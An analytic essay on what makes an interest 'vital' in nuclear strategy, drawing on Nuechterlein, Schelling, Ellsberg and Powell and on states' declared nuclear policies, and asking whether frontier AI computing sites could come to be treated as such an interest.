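# Vital Interests in Nuclear Strategy, and Whether Frontier AI Computing Could Become One

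## What a vital interest is, and the nuclear terms the question needs

In nuclear strategy, a vital interest is one for which a state would accept a real chance of nuclear war. Strategists usually include the homeland, the political regime, the nuclear forces that protect both, and certain allies. It is less clear whether an economic or technological asset could ever be a vital interest. The question arose over oil during the Cold War, and it now arises again over the data centres that train and run the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models.

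Governments use the word "vital" far more freely than this. The American political scientist Donald Nuechterlein gave several examples in a chapter of *Understanding U.S. Strategy* (1983), edited by Terry Heyns. President Kennedy decided in 1961 that South Vietnam was vital to the United States, and in 1964 Congress extended the claim to all of Southeast Asia. By the early 1980s few Americans believed that any of the Southeast Asian mainland had ever been vital. President Carter declared the Persian Gulf vital in January 1980. Such declarations are easy to make, but a nuclear war fought over one could destroy the country that made it. The Nautilus Institute, a security research organisation, suggests that later generations would ask whether the disputed territory had been worth the damage. They would almost certainly answer no for most of what governments have called vital.

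### Deterrence, credibility and nuclear risk

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response to it. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a set of lecture notes, separates deterrence by punishment, which threatens unacceptable harm after the act, from deterrence by denial, which persuades the opponent that an attack would fail or bring excessive losses. Both differ from compellence, the harder task of making an opponent do something it otherwise would not. All three depend on credibility, which is how strongly an opponent believes a state would carry out its threat.

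Nuclear weapons changed what makes a threat credible. Slantchev (2014) explains in *National Security Strategy* that in earlier wars, a state generally had to overcome the enemy's defences before it could inflict the greatest harm on the enemy's people. A nuclear-armed state can inflict that harm without first overcoming those defences, and so can its opponent. It therefore matters whose nuclear forces would survive the first attack. A state has a first-strike capability if it can destroy the opponent's means of retaliation, and a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union both acquired a second-strike capability through large numbers of weapons, hardened missile silos and submarines that were difficult to find.

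Slantchev concludes that once both sides could do this, the threat to use nuclear weapons lost all credibility, because carrying it out meant suicide. That seems too strong as a general statement. A country already under nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating, so its threat to do so remains believable. But a threat to start a nuclear war over something smaller becomes hard to believe.

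Leaders who could not plausibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still threaten to raise the risk of one. A government that would never order a nuclear strike over a disputed city might send troops there or put its forces on alert, and each step raises the chance that it loses control of events. Strategists call this a threat that leaves something to chance. Nuclear risk here means the chance that a course of action ends in nuclear war, and a government can run that risk without deciding to use nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States prepared to invade Cuba without knowing that Soviet commanders there had operational nuclear missiles and the practical ability to fire them. A commander under attack and out of contact with Moscow could have begun a nuclear war that neither government had chosen. According to Slantchev, the Soviet leader Nikita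 Khrushchev backed down because he knew of this danger.

How much risk a state will run depends on what is at stake for it. Its critical risk is the highest chance of nuclear war it would accept before giving up the interest in dispute. The balance of interests describes which side cares more about the stakes, and so will run more risk. Opponents have to guess at both the critical risk and the balance of interests, partly from declaratory policy, which is what a government says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons.

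The guess is hardest when the interest belongs to another state. Extended deterrence is a threat to use nuclear weapons to protect another state. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that wants the United States to shed such commitments, argues that the threat becomes less credible when the protected state's fate is not vital to its protector. SWP, a German research institute, finds that this problem has had a major effect on American nuclear doctrine. The United States has sought a range of graduated nuclear options, directed mainly at an opponent's military forces, because a limited threat on behalf of an ally is easier to believe than an unlimited one.

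### Nuechterlein's four levels of interest

Outside nuclear strategy, "vital" usually means something closer to "worth fighting for". In *National interests and foreign policy* (1976), Nuechterlein complained that ministers, strategists and academics all used the term as though everyone understood it. He proposed a grid with four levels of intensity across the top and four kinds of interest down the side: defence of the homeland, economic well-being, a favourable world order and the promotion of values (which he called ideology in 1976). The definitions and examples below come from his 1983 chapter.

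| Level | What is at stake | Example for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The country's existence, through attack or the threat of attack | Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 |
| Vital | Serious harm, likely unless the country takes strong measures, including conventional force | The independence of Western Europe |
| Major | Possible damage to political, economic or social well-being | The flow of Persian Gulf oil |
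| Peripheral | Harm to private companies abroad, with little effect on the nation | Trade with the Soviet Union |

The most important distinction is between vital and major interests. Nuechterlein drew it by asking whether the issue was so important that the president must be prepared to use force if every other effort failed. An interest was vital if the country could not tolerate the outcome, and major if it could and should compromise, even painfully. His rule of thumb was that a state with at least one vital interest at stake will probably fight if it has to, while a state with none will probably negotiate. In his account, most wars occur when two or more countries each have an interest at the vital or survival level. Drew and Snow (1988), in *Making Strategy*, a textbook from the US Air Force's Air University, similarly identify a vital interest by an unwillingness to compromise and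 a willingness to go to war.

Nuechterlein applied the test to an economic asset, Gulf oil. To call it vital, he argued, one would have to prove that losing it would be an economic disaster for the non-communist world. The Arab embargo of 1973 had been "painful but bearable", President Nixon had not resorted to force, and importers had since coped with a steep fall in Iranian exports. He therefore disagreed with Carter's declaration and rated the oil a major interest. Yet he also thought that the United States probably had a vital interest, for reasons of world order, in keeping Saudi exports free from Soviet or Iranian intimidation. The oil thus counted for more when a hostile power might control it than when the market ran short.

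The 1976 article is stricter about survival, the top level of the scale. If survival means an immediate and credible threat to a country's existence and form of government, no economic issue can qualify by itself, and only national defence can. Economic interests could still reach the vital level, where Nuechterlein placed American trade with Canada and Mexico. On his terms, a technological asset could be worth a conventional war for economic reasons alone, but it could become a matter of survival only if its loss, or a rival's possession of it, exposed the country to destruction.

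Ćurčić, Dragišić and Dabetić (2024), in *Matrix Adaptation for Modern Challenges*, describe the scale as one of the most widely used tools in research on national interests, but they note that placing an issue on it is subjective and that analysts may reach different results. Carter and Nuechterlein rated the same oil differently. In a 1978 book, Nuechterlein offered sixteen factors of value, cost and risk to guide the judgment, which may make it more orderly without making it objective. Ratings also change with circumstances. By Nuechterlein's account, Cuba was a vital interest for Eisenhower in 1960, a major one for Kennedy after the failed Bay of Pigs landing, a survival interest in October 1962 when Washington discovered Soviet missiles there, and a major one again under Carter.

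### The narrower nuclear meaning

In the nuclear sense, "vital" covers everything at Nuechterlein's top level, survival, and some of what he placed at his second level, which he called vital. The second level cannot simply substitute for the nuclear category, because he defined it by conventional force. The United States fought a long war over South Vietnam, which its leaders had called vital, without using nuclear weapons. Drew and Snow attribute that restraint to international and domestic politics, and perhaps to cultural values. The survival level alone is too narrow, because Nuechterlein rated Western Europe below it, yet American forces equipped with nuclear weapons had been stationed there since the 1950s to warn the Soviet Union against attack.

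From here on, "vital interest" therefore means an interest for which a state would accept a real chance of nuclear war. There is no agreed numerical threshold for a real chance, but the danger must be one that leaders can see and choose to accept, rather than the remote possibility of disaster present in almost any quarrel between nuclear-armed states. Leaders need not intend a nuclear strike. Defending a vital interest can endanger something more important. As Drew and Snow point out, a war to save Western Europe could have escalated until it destroyed the United States.

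### Frontier compute

Frontier compute is the chips, data centres and power supply that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. Much of it sits in large, conspicuous sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI, a research group, expects its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Computing capacity has grown faster than power, and Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Most of the sites it tracks are in the United States, and a rival could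 find them much as Epoch does, from satellite images, permits and company announcements. The argument connecting these sites with nuclear war is that a lead in AI could decide the balance of power, or even confer a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones.

### Asset, ground and signal

If a rival destroyed the New Carlisle site with a conventional missile, the United States would lose chips, buildings and electrical equipment, and whatever the site would have produced before its owners could replace it. That loss is the worth of the asset, and it would be smaller if other data centres could take over the work. But the missile would also have hit Indiana and probably killed people there. Territory has a value separate from the assets on it, and Drew and Snow use territorial integrity as their example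 to explain what a vital interest is. A fierce American response would therefore be weak evidence of the value of computing, since a missile that hit an Indiana steelworks might provoke the same response.

Washington would also have to judge what the attacker meant to do next, so an attack is a signal whether or not the attacker intends one. A missile that looked like the start of a campaign against American nuclear forces would cause alarm far out of proportion to the physical damage. Slantchev explains that if a state's retaliatory forces are vulnerable, its opponent has a reason to strike them first, and the state, knowing this, has a reason to strike even earlier.

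The signal can also calm a government. On 28 October 1962 the American air defence command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Its officers waited for an explosion that never came, and then learned that a radar operator had loaded a test tape by mistake. Slantchev suggests that they waited because an unprovoked attack with a single missile seemed unlikely.

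Historical cases usually mix the three elements. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, it crippled much of the American battle fleet, struck American territory and, as *Nuclear Deterrence* recounts, cleared the way for its assault on the rest of the western Pacific. We therefore can't tell from the American decision to go to war how much the ships alone were worth. The best evidence about an asset's own value comes from cases where the territory and the signal matter less, such as an attack on property abroad or at sea, or sabotage that clearly won't lead to further attacks.

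### The owner's decision and the rival's decision

A second confusion is over who takes the risk. The owner of an asset decides whether to risk nuclear war to protect it or to avenge its loss. A threat might save the asset before an attack, but retaliation cannot bring it back afterwards. The owner would then need another reason to risk nuclear war, such as the violation of its territory, the fear of a further attack, or the wish to make its future threats credible. An owner might therefore sensibly threaten more than it would carry out, and a rival who understood this would discount the threat.

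A rival decides whether to risk nuclear war to destroy the asset. An attack on a data centre would normally be preventive, meant to stop an opponent from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, tries to forestall a blow that the attacker expects very soon. For a preventive attack, the rival has to believe that waiting is more dangerous than striking, but it need not want the asset or be suffering any harm from it now. Some Americans reasoned this way about the Soviet Union early in the nuclear age. They thought that war was coming in any case, that a surprise attack would give the United States excellent odds, and that those odds would only get worse. The idea never got far, mainly, according to Slantchev, because a democracy can hardly begin, in cold blood, a war that would kill millions of civilians. The growth of the Soviet arsenal then made it doubtful that a first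 strike would destroy enough weapons.

The owner of an object and a rival can disagree about whether it is worth risking war over. In 1962 the Soviet Union owned the missiles in Cuba and the United States wanted them removed. Nuechterlein believed that Washington would have ordered an invasion if Moscow had not withdrawn them, so the United States was apparently ready to run more risk to remove the missiles than the Soviet Union was to keep them. Frontier compute could produce the same imbalance. A government might regard the loss of a data centre as a grave economic injury but not think it worth a nuclear war, while a rival that expected the models inside to leave it defenceless might risk such a war to destroy the building. By Nuechterlein's rule about how wars begin, the danger would be greatest if both governments thought the stakes were worth that risk.

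## Theory: why some interests make nuclear threats believable

Strategists give two reasons why an interest can be worth risking nuclear war. The first is the harm that losing it would do to the state. An enemy invasion that overran a country would ruin it whatever its leaders had said beforehand. The second is how far leaders have committed themselves to defending it. If they promise to defend a place so publicly that a retreat would discredit their other promises, the place can become worth more to them than anything in it. An economic asset could qualify for either reason. We would need to know how much damage its loss would do to judge the first, and the history of promises and deployments to judge the second.

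### Who decides that an interest is vital

In a chapter of *War and Politics* (1973), the American strategist Bernard Brodie asked who determines vital interests, and how. He answered that the leaders of a sovereign state do, by fallible and usually biased judgment, and that no objective standard can replace that judgment. The book came out as the American commitment to South Vietnam was collapsing. According to Zellen (2015), in *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb*, Brodie modelled its approach on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who held that the value of a war's political object should determine what a state sacrifices for it. Brodie's answer complicates the first explanation because leaders act on their estimate of the damage from losing an interest, and that estimate can be badly wrong, as it was for the Americans who called South Vietnam vital.

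In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling described how leaders can create a vital interest. He began with the national border. As a very tentative approximation, he wrote, a threat to defend the homeland is credible even if unspoken, while a government has to work to make its other threats credible. For example, nobody supposed that Churchill had recalculated British interests before saying that the British would fight on the beaches, whereas declaring war on Germany over Poland had been a matter of policy.

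A government can make a threat believable by removing its own alternatives to carrying it out. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island beside the Communist-held mainland, from which he could hardly evacuate them under fire. If the Communists attacked, he would have to fight, and the United States would probably have to help him. This gave Washington a commitment it might not have wanted. A government can also stake its reputation, as Congress did with its 1955 resolution on Formosa, now usually called Taiwan. Schelling thought the resolution strengthened the American obligation as well as announcing it. But he warned that such resolutions would lose their force if Congress passed one for every small place it wanted the Soviet Union to leave alone.

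Leaders do not fully control this process, because much of it depends on what opponents expect. For a decade, Americans talked as though China were as much a part of the Soviet bloc as Siberia, and Schelling thought this had given Moscow a commitment to defend China that it would have struggled to create alone. He also doubted that admitting Greece or the Philippines to the Union would make them American soil, since the rest of the world would not take their statehood for granted. Commitment can therefore add a great deal to the value of an interest, but only if opponents find it plausible.

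### Critical risk

Whichever explanation is right, a leader in a crisis has to weigh the loss of the interest against the chance of nuclear war. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, presented a framework for doing so in a March 1959 lecture, later printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). In this framework, the victim of a threat can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Carrying out the punishment usually hurts the threatener too, so the victim cannot be sure that it will follow.

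Suppose that giving up the interest would cost the victim V, that a nuclear war would cost it C (including the loss of the interest), and that keeping the interest in peace would cost it nothing. If it yields, it loses V for certain. If it stands firm and the chance of war is p, its expected loss is p × C. Standing firm is the better choice as long as p × C is less than V, which means that

p < V/C

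The ratio V/C is the state's critical risk. If V is 1 and C is 100, the critical risk is 1%. At a 0.5% chance of war, standing firm has an expected loss of 0.5, so the state should hold on. At 2%, the expected loss is 2, so it should give way.

Even 1% is a demanding standard. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people and we counted only deaths, the interest would have to be worth a million lives. The ratio is the same in any unit, but there is no agreed way to measure a lost province or a lost industry in the same units as a destroyed country.

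The answer also depends on what would happen after the state yielded. If the opponent would then make further demands, yielding would also risk war. In the example, the state could accept about a 2% risk of war now if it expected a 1% chance of a later war after yielding, and none after standing firm and surviving the crisis.

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, uses a slightly fuller formula. He defines a state's resolve as the highest risk of a nuclear strike it would run to prevail, and writes it as (w + s)/(w + d). Here w is the gain from prevailing, s is the loss from submitting and d is the loss if events go out of control. When w is zero, this is V/C. A state that would also gain something by winning has more resolve. For example, if s is 1 and d is 100, increasing w from 0 to 1 raises resolve from 1% to almost 2%.

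Because C depends on the opponent's arsenal, the same interest can be worth nuclear risk against one opponent and not against another. If C were 20 instead of 100 for a war with a small nuclear state, the critical risk would be 5%. But Powell expects American policymakers to regard even a very limited attack on the United States as far worse than staying out of a regional dispute. He cites a calculation by the physicist Steve Fetter that one 20-kiloton weapon dropped on a sparsely populated city without civil defences would kill 40,000 people and injure another 40,000.

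### Homeland, regime and retaliatory forces

The survival of the homeland qualifies because V is almost as large as C in this case. A country facing annihilation would lose nearly everything a nuclear war could take from it, so its critical risk approaches 100%. Schram (2025) argues in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* that only a threat of this kind would lead a state to launch a deliberate strategic strike against an opponent that could retaliate.

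Most attacks on a homeland would not threaten its survival, however. A large country could lose a border district with little economic effect. Schelling argued for defending it anyway, because an American government that let the Soviet Union have California could not then convince it that the United States would defend Oregon, Florida or Maine. The district matters mainly because it is inside the country's boundary, and the clearer that boundary is, the easier it is to defend with threats. Schelling thought that the oceans gave the United States a clearer boundary than the Soviet Union had. A war in Iran or Central Europe could have spilled into Soviet territory through hot pursuit or stray bombing, but not into California.

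Regime continuity qualifies partly because the people who would lose power also decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Invaders who overthrow a government may leave most of the population alive, so for the country as a whole V may be well below C. But a ruler who expects to die in either a defeat or a nuclear war has little reason to prefer defeat. Brodie's question about who determines vital interests is therefore especially important for dictatorships. A democratic leader can lose office without losing much else, though foreign conquest would end the constitution as well as the government. Powell concludes that the risk of nuclear war will generally deter the United States from trying to overthrow the regimes of small nuclear states, because the balance of resolve so clearly favours those states.

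Retaliatory forces are valuable because without them a state could not threaten to punish an attack on its cities, its government or its allies. Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that American forces might be so exposed to surprise attack that Soviet leaders could expect retaliation to cause less destruction than Russia had suffered in earlier wars.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, put this danger into a formula. There he used "critical risk" for something slightly different, the chance of being attacked at which a state would be as willing to strike as to wait. It equals

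(value of peace − value of striking first) / (value of peace − value of being struck first)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Soviet leaders valued peace at 0 and being struck first at −100. If a Soviet surprise attack would destroy nearly all the American bombers on the ground, striking first might be worth −20. Soviet leaders would then prefer to strike if they thought an American attack more than 20% likely, and a faulty radar reading in a crisis might persuade them of that. If the United States moved its weapons into submarines and hardened silos, striking first might be worth −90, and Soviet leaders would wait unless they thought an American attack more than 90% likely. Ellsberg used this reasoning to object to placing unprotected American missiles in Europe. Few of those missiles would survive a Soviet attack, but they would make an American first strike more effective, which would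 give Soviet leaders more reason to fear one and to strike first.

A state needs to protect its ability to retaliate, which it could keep even after losing some weapons. The location of the weapons also matters. Schelling thought an enemy might attack American missiles on ships at sea in circumstances where it would not dare to attack missiles in California. Some strategists used this to argue against putting the whole force at sea, even though ships and submarines might be harder to find.

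### Allies, and the doubts of de Gaulle and Kissinger

Nuclear threats made on behalf of an ally are harder to believe because a state can lose an ally and survive. In 1961, French President Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, and he built a French nuclear force partly because he thought it would not. In 1979, former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told an audience in Brussels that Europeans should stop asking for nuclear assurances that the United States could not possibly mean, or should not want to carry out if it did. Under the formula, if nuclear war were certain to follow, defending an ally would make sense only if the ally were worth as much as all of American society.

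American strategists answered partly by pointing to the troops in West Berlin. Schelling put the garrison at 7,000 Americans in an allied force of 12,000, too few to hold off the Soviet army. But "they can die", he wrote, and the United States could hardly have let the matter end there. This is a good reason to expect an American response, but not necessarily a nuclear one. Such a commitment could also be narrow. Western troops occupied the western sectors, and the obligation to the city as a whole was vague. When East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, the Western governments could therefore decide that they were not obliged to knock it down.

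Another answer was reputation, which raises V. If the loss of Berlin would persuade Soviet leaders that the United States would not fight for Paris, Washington would lose much more than Berlin by yielding. Suppose Berlin alone were worth 0.1 on a scale where the loss from nuclear war is 100, and the damage to other American commitments added another 2.9. The critical risk would then rise from 0.1% to 3%. Schelling considered this interdependence the main reason for many American commitments, and thought it could bind the United States even without a treaty. He suggested that when China attacked India in 1962, Washington may have been almost as committed to India's survival as if it had signed a treaty.

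The reputation argument can justify taking too many risks. A state that ran a 1% risk of war in each of ten disputes would face nearly a 10% chance of war overall. The argument also assumes that opponents who see a state back down in one dispute will expect it to back down in others. If Soviet leaders instead judged each dispute mainly by what was at stake in it, an American president who risked war over Berlin to protect Paris would have done little to make Paris safer.

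We find the threat that leaves something to chance the most convincing answer, because it requires only a modest V. A president who would never trade New York for Paris might accept a small chance of losing New York, and a Soviet leader who faced a similar chance of losing Moscow might decide to leave Paris alone. De Gaulle had asked about trading one city for the other with certainty, which no president needed to promise. There is evidence that leaders have reasoned this way. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that leading American officials in the Cuban missile crisis thought nuclear war could come without either side deliberately choosing it. Trachtenberg also found that they accepted some risk of war and used that risk to limit what the Soviet Union could do.

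In his lecture, Ellsberg had already listed four ways to make a costly threat plausible: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Khrushchev tried the last in 1959, when he told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that Soviet rockets would fly "automatically" if the United States sent tanks to hold Berlin. Schelling doubted that a government that had to look responsible could keep up such an act for long.

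In Schram's model, the risk of nuclear escalation makes a conventional war worse for the defender as well as the attacker, so the defender may need stronger conventional forces to remain willing to fight. The model also assumes that the danger grows the longer a war lasts, and that evenly matched armies fight for longer. If the danger at any one moment is small, a war between equal forces in the model is nearly three times as likely to end in a nuclear exchange as one that the defender has a 90% chance of winning. Schram thinks that a wish to shorten the period of danger may help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so quickly and forcefully.

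Allies can therefore be vital interests in the sense used here, but a state that guarantees an ally's security is promising to risk its own destruction. A promise to accept certain destruction would be much harder to believe.

### Competition in risk

In a crisis, each side has a critical risk and has to guess the other's. The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that when each side can destroy the other, the outcome depends more on how much they care and how much risk they will run than on who has more weapons. He expected the side defending the status quo to have the advantage in most disputes, since states usually care more about keeping what they have than about gaining something new. This advantage would help the owner of an asset against a rival that merely wanted it, but much less against a rival that feared how the owner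 would use it, because both would then be trying to avoid a loss.

Powell treats such a crisis as an auction in which the bids are levels of risk. Each side decides how much danger it will tolerate, and the crisis continues until one gives up or events get out of control. By the time the lower bidder quits, both sides have run the same risk. A state that knows it is less resolute has no reason to take part, so there should be no crisis when the balance of resolve is clear. Crises happen when each side thinks the other may give way first. As a crisis goes on, each side learns that its opponent is more resolute than it had thought.

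States in this model stop well short of the maximum risk they would accept, because holding out a little longer adds to the danger and makes the opponent only somewhat more likely to quit. In one of Powell's examples, each side sees a 50% chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%.

The side with more at stake does not always win. In an earlier model, from *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), Powell found that the less resolute state sometimes prevails because neither side knows how resolute the other is. Military strength may also matter. These auction models leave it out, but a later model of Powell's included a trade-off in which a state that uses more force also raises the risk of escalation. He found that the challenger used less force when the balance of resolve was more likely to favour the defender.

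### What the theory implies for an economic asset

For most economic assets, V should be small compared with C. If a state can rebuild a destroyed refinery in two years, it loses the cost of rebuilding plus two years of output, however much the refinery would have earned over its lifetime. Compensation reduces the loss further. A government that gives up an oilfield in return for a payment worth four-fifths of its value loses only the remaining fifth. If the oilfield was worth 1 on the earlier scale, the critical risk falls from 1% to 0.2%. Retaliatory forces are much harder to compensate for, because a state that had surrendered them might be unable to make the other side pay.

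Opponents can also divide most economic assets. They can split oil revenue in any proportion, so they seldom have to choose between all of it and war. But being divisible makes an asset harder to protect with a nuclear threat. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, describes "salami tactics", in which an opponent takes steps that are each too small to trigger the threatened response. If a rival took an asset worth 1 in ten equal slices, the owner's critical risk would be 0.1% for each slice, compared with 1% for the whole asset. The owner might give up the asset piece by piece unless it could convince its rival that losing one slice meant losing them all.

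The owner could try to strengthen its position with Schelling's methods. It could announce that it would treat an attack on one facility as an attack on all of them, station troops at each, or build the facilities at home. Schelling remarked that Quemoy could not be moved to California but weapons could, and many factories could be moved too. These measures would make a threat more credible, but the state would then be running risks to protect its soldiers, territory or reputation as well as the asset. They might also work less well for an industry than for a city, because it is harder to say where an industry begins and ends. *Contra Schelling* identifies the defence of Berlin as the central problem behind Schelling's early work, and West Berlin had a boundary that everyone could see.

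An asset is probably vital in itself only if losing it would resemble losing retaliatory forces, in that the loss would leave the rest of the country exposed and an opponent could exploit this before the owner could rebuild. Losing a refinery or a steelworks would not have this effect. Losing a technology that decided the military balance might, so the argument about frontier compute depends on the models' capabilities rather than the cost of the data centers.

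An asset that fails this test can still lead to nuclear war. In Schram's model, both sides value such an asset and neither would launch a deliberate nuclear strike for it, but a conventional war over it might still escalate. Leaders could get into such a war by underestimating p, which would not show that they had considered the asset worth the risk.

### Why theory cannot supply the value of V

Nobody can observe V. Leaders have reason to exaggerate it before a crisis, and they may not know it themselves until they have to choose. Schelling described American commitments as closer to predictions than to policies, because no government can work out in advance what it would do in every contingency. Ellsberg similarly regarded all the payoffs in his framework as subjective.

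We also can't reliably infer V from what states do. If a government stands firm, we can infer at most that its critical risk was higher than the chance of war it perceived. If it thought the danger was negligible, we learn almost nothing. Even a visible risk may be a poor guide, since the state in Powell's example had a resolve of 10% but revealed only 1.5%. And if opponents mostly leave the clearest vital interests alone, crises will tend to concern interests whose value was in doubt.

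Finally, the formula assumes that leaders weigh costs and probabilities. McDermott argues that emotions can introduce chance into nuclear bargaining in ways that contradict this assumption. A leader whose country has just been attacked may want revenge even though retaliation would recover nothing. We could add the desire for revenge to V, but if we adjust V afterward to fit whatever leaders did, the formula can't explain their decisions, because it would be consistent with any decision.

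## Declared policy: what nuclear-armed states say they would protect

Declaratory policy is the most obvious place to look for what governments value enough to risk nuclear war. Some governments name what they would protect, such as territory, allies or simply "vital interests", while others name the acts they would respond to, such as an invasion or a nuclear attack. A list of acts is usually more informative because it gives some idea of how badly an interest would have to be harmed before a government considered using nuclear weapons.

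### What the nine states list

In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the document that sets out American nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", to defend the vital interests of the United States, its allies and its partners. The Biden administration kept this position in 2022, while calling the deterrence of nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of American nuclear weapons. Neither administration defined "vital interests". American declared policy was reportedly unchanged in August 2026.

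The British government would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, which include the defence of its NATO allies. It is deliberately ambiguous about when, how and on what scale it would use them. Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in its 2021 Integrated Review it reserved the right to reconsider the promise if chemical or biological weapons, or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", made this necessary. The concern was with technology that someone might use as a weapon against Britain, rather than technology that Britain owned and wanted to protect.

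Russia's list is longer. In November 2024 President Putin approved a new version of the *Fundamentals of State Policy in the Field of Nuclear Deterrence*, which has five conditions for possible nuclear use:

- reliable warning of a ballistic missile attack on Russia or its allies
- the use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces and facilities abroad
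- an attack on state or military sites that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response
- a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus
- reliable warning that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and are crossing the Russian border

The new condition is looser than the 2020 version, which required a conventional attack to threaten the very existence of the Russian state. The new document separately lists the dangers that Russia wants its nuclear forces to deter. Two of these concern infrastructure: an attempt to isolate part of the country by blocking vital transport links, and an attack on facilities whose destruction could cause an environmental disaster. Neither is among the five conditions under which Russia says it could use nuclear weapons.

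North Korea passed a law in September 2022 that allows nuclear use in response to an actual or imminent attack on its leadership, its nuclear command or its important strategic sites, even if the attack is not nuclear. The law also allows nuclear use to respond to a catastrophic threat to the state or its people, or to stop a war from expanding. It does not define "strategic site", so the term could include a missile base or a power station. A year later North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into the constitution.

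China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will not use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. The "core interests" listed in the government's 2011 white paper on peaceful development include sovereignty, territorial integrity, reunification, the political system, and the basic conditions for sustainable economic and social development. China therefore puts an economic interest in its highest category but, if we take the promise at face value, would not use nuclear weapons first even to defend its territory.

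India made a similar but weaker promise in 2003. It would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, though it kept the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so outsiders have to infer its policy. The historian Avner Cohen, in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998), described four situations, all concerning national survival, that Israeli planners of the mid-1960s thought might justify nuclear use: an Arab breakthrough into populated areas, the destruction of Israel's air force, devastating air attacks or chemical or biological attacks on cities, and a nuclear attack.

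| State | What it says it would protect or answer | Economic or technological interest |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its own vital interests and those of allies and partners, in extreme circumstances | Attacks on infrastructure, named in 2018 but not in 2022 |
| Britain | Itself and its NATO allies, in extreme circumstances of self-defence | None, but mentions new technologies as a possible threat |
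| France | Vital interests, with territory, population and sovereignty as the usual core | "Strategic supplies", named conditionally in 2006 |
| Russia | Nuclear attack, attacks on nuclear command, massed air attack, and critical conventional threats to itself or Belarus | Transport links, as something to protect through deterrence |
| China | Nuclear attack only | Development is a "core interest", but with no nuclear threat attached |
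| North Korea | Attacks on leaders, nuclear command or strategic sites, and threats to the state's existence | Possibly, as "strategic" sites |
| Pakistan | No published doctrine; a senior official has named four thresholds | "Economic strangling" |
| India | Nuclear attack, and possibly a major biological or chemical attack | None |
| Israel | Nothing declared; probably national survival | None known |

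These lists mostly agree with the theory. States whose policies allow first use of nuclear weapons focus mainly on protecting their survival, territory or allies. Russia, North Korea and, in 2018, the United States also singled out attacks on nuclear forces or the systems that control them, as we would expect if retaliatory forces matter because everything else depends on them. Economic and technological interests appear rarely, and usually with a qualification.

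### Chirac's "strategic supplies"

France is the best-known exception. French presidents explain nuclear policy in person, usually in one major speech per term, and Jacques Chirac gave his on 19 January 2006 at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany. Chirac (2006), in *[O]ur concept for the use of nuclear weapons remains unchanged*, said that the integrity of French territory, the protection of the population and the free exercise of sovereignty would always be the core of France's vital interests. He did not limit vital interests to this core, and gave "safeguarding our strategic supplies or the defence of allied countries" as examples of other interests that France must protect.

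He said that the president would have to assess the scale and possible consequences of any "unbearable act of aggression, threat or blackmail" against these interests, and that the president might then conclude, if it came to that, that such a case touched France's vital interests. He did not say that they were already vital interests. Even if the president judged an act unbearable, French supplies would not automatically come under nuclear protection. An ordinary embargo or a steep rise in prices would presumably not count as unbearable.

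Many reports omitted Chirac's conditional wording. The Arms Control Association's *Chirac Outlines Expanded Nuclear Doctrine* reported that France's vital interests now included strategic supplies and the defence of allies. *French Nuclear Deterrence According to President Chirac*, from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, similarly described the concept as broader than before. Parillo (2006) went further in *Nouveauté in Nuclear Deterrence*, writing that Chirac would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons to protect these interests, which Chirac had not said.

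Chirac had not mentioned oil either. Parillo quoted Dominique Moïsi, of the French Institute of International Relations, who thought that "strategic supplies" meant oil and that the French were thinking of Iran. The speech offers some support for this, since Chirac had earlier listed the sharing of raw materials and the distribution of natural resources among the new sources of instability. Two weeks after the speech, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chirac Reasserts French Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2006), Defence Minister Michèle Alliot-Marie told the Senate that strategic supplies could include energy supplies in future. Her answer makes energy the most likely meaning, but it did not commit France to fighting a nuclear war for oil.

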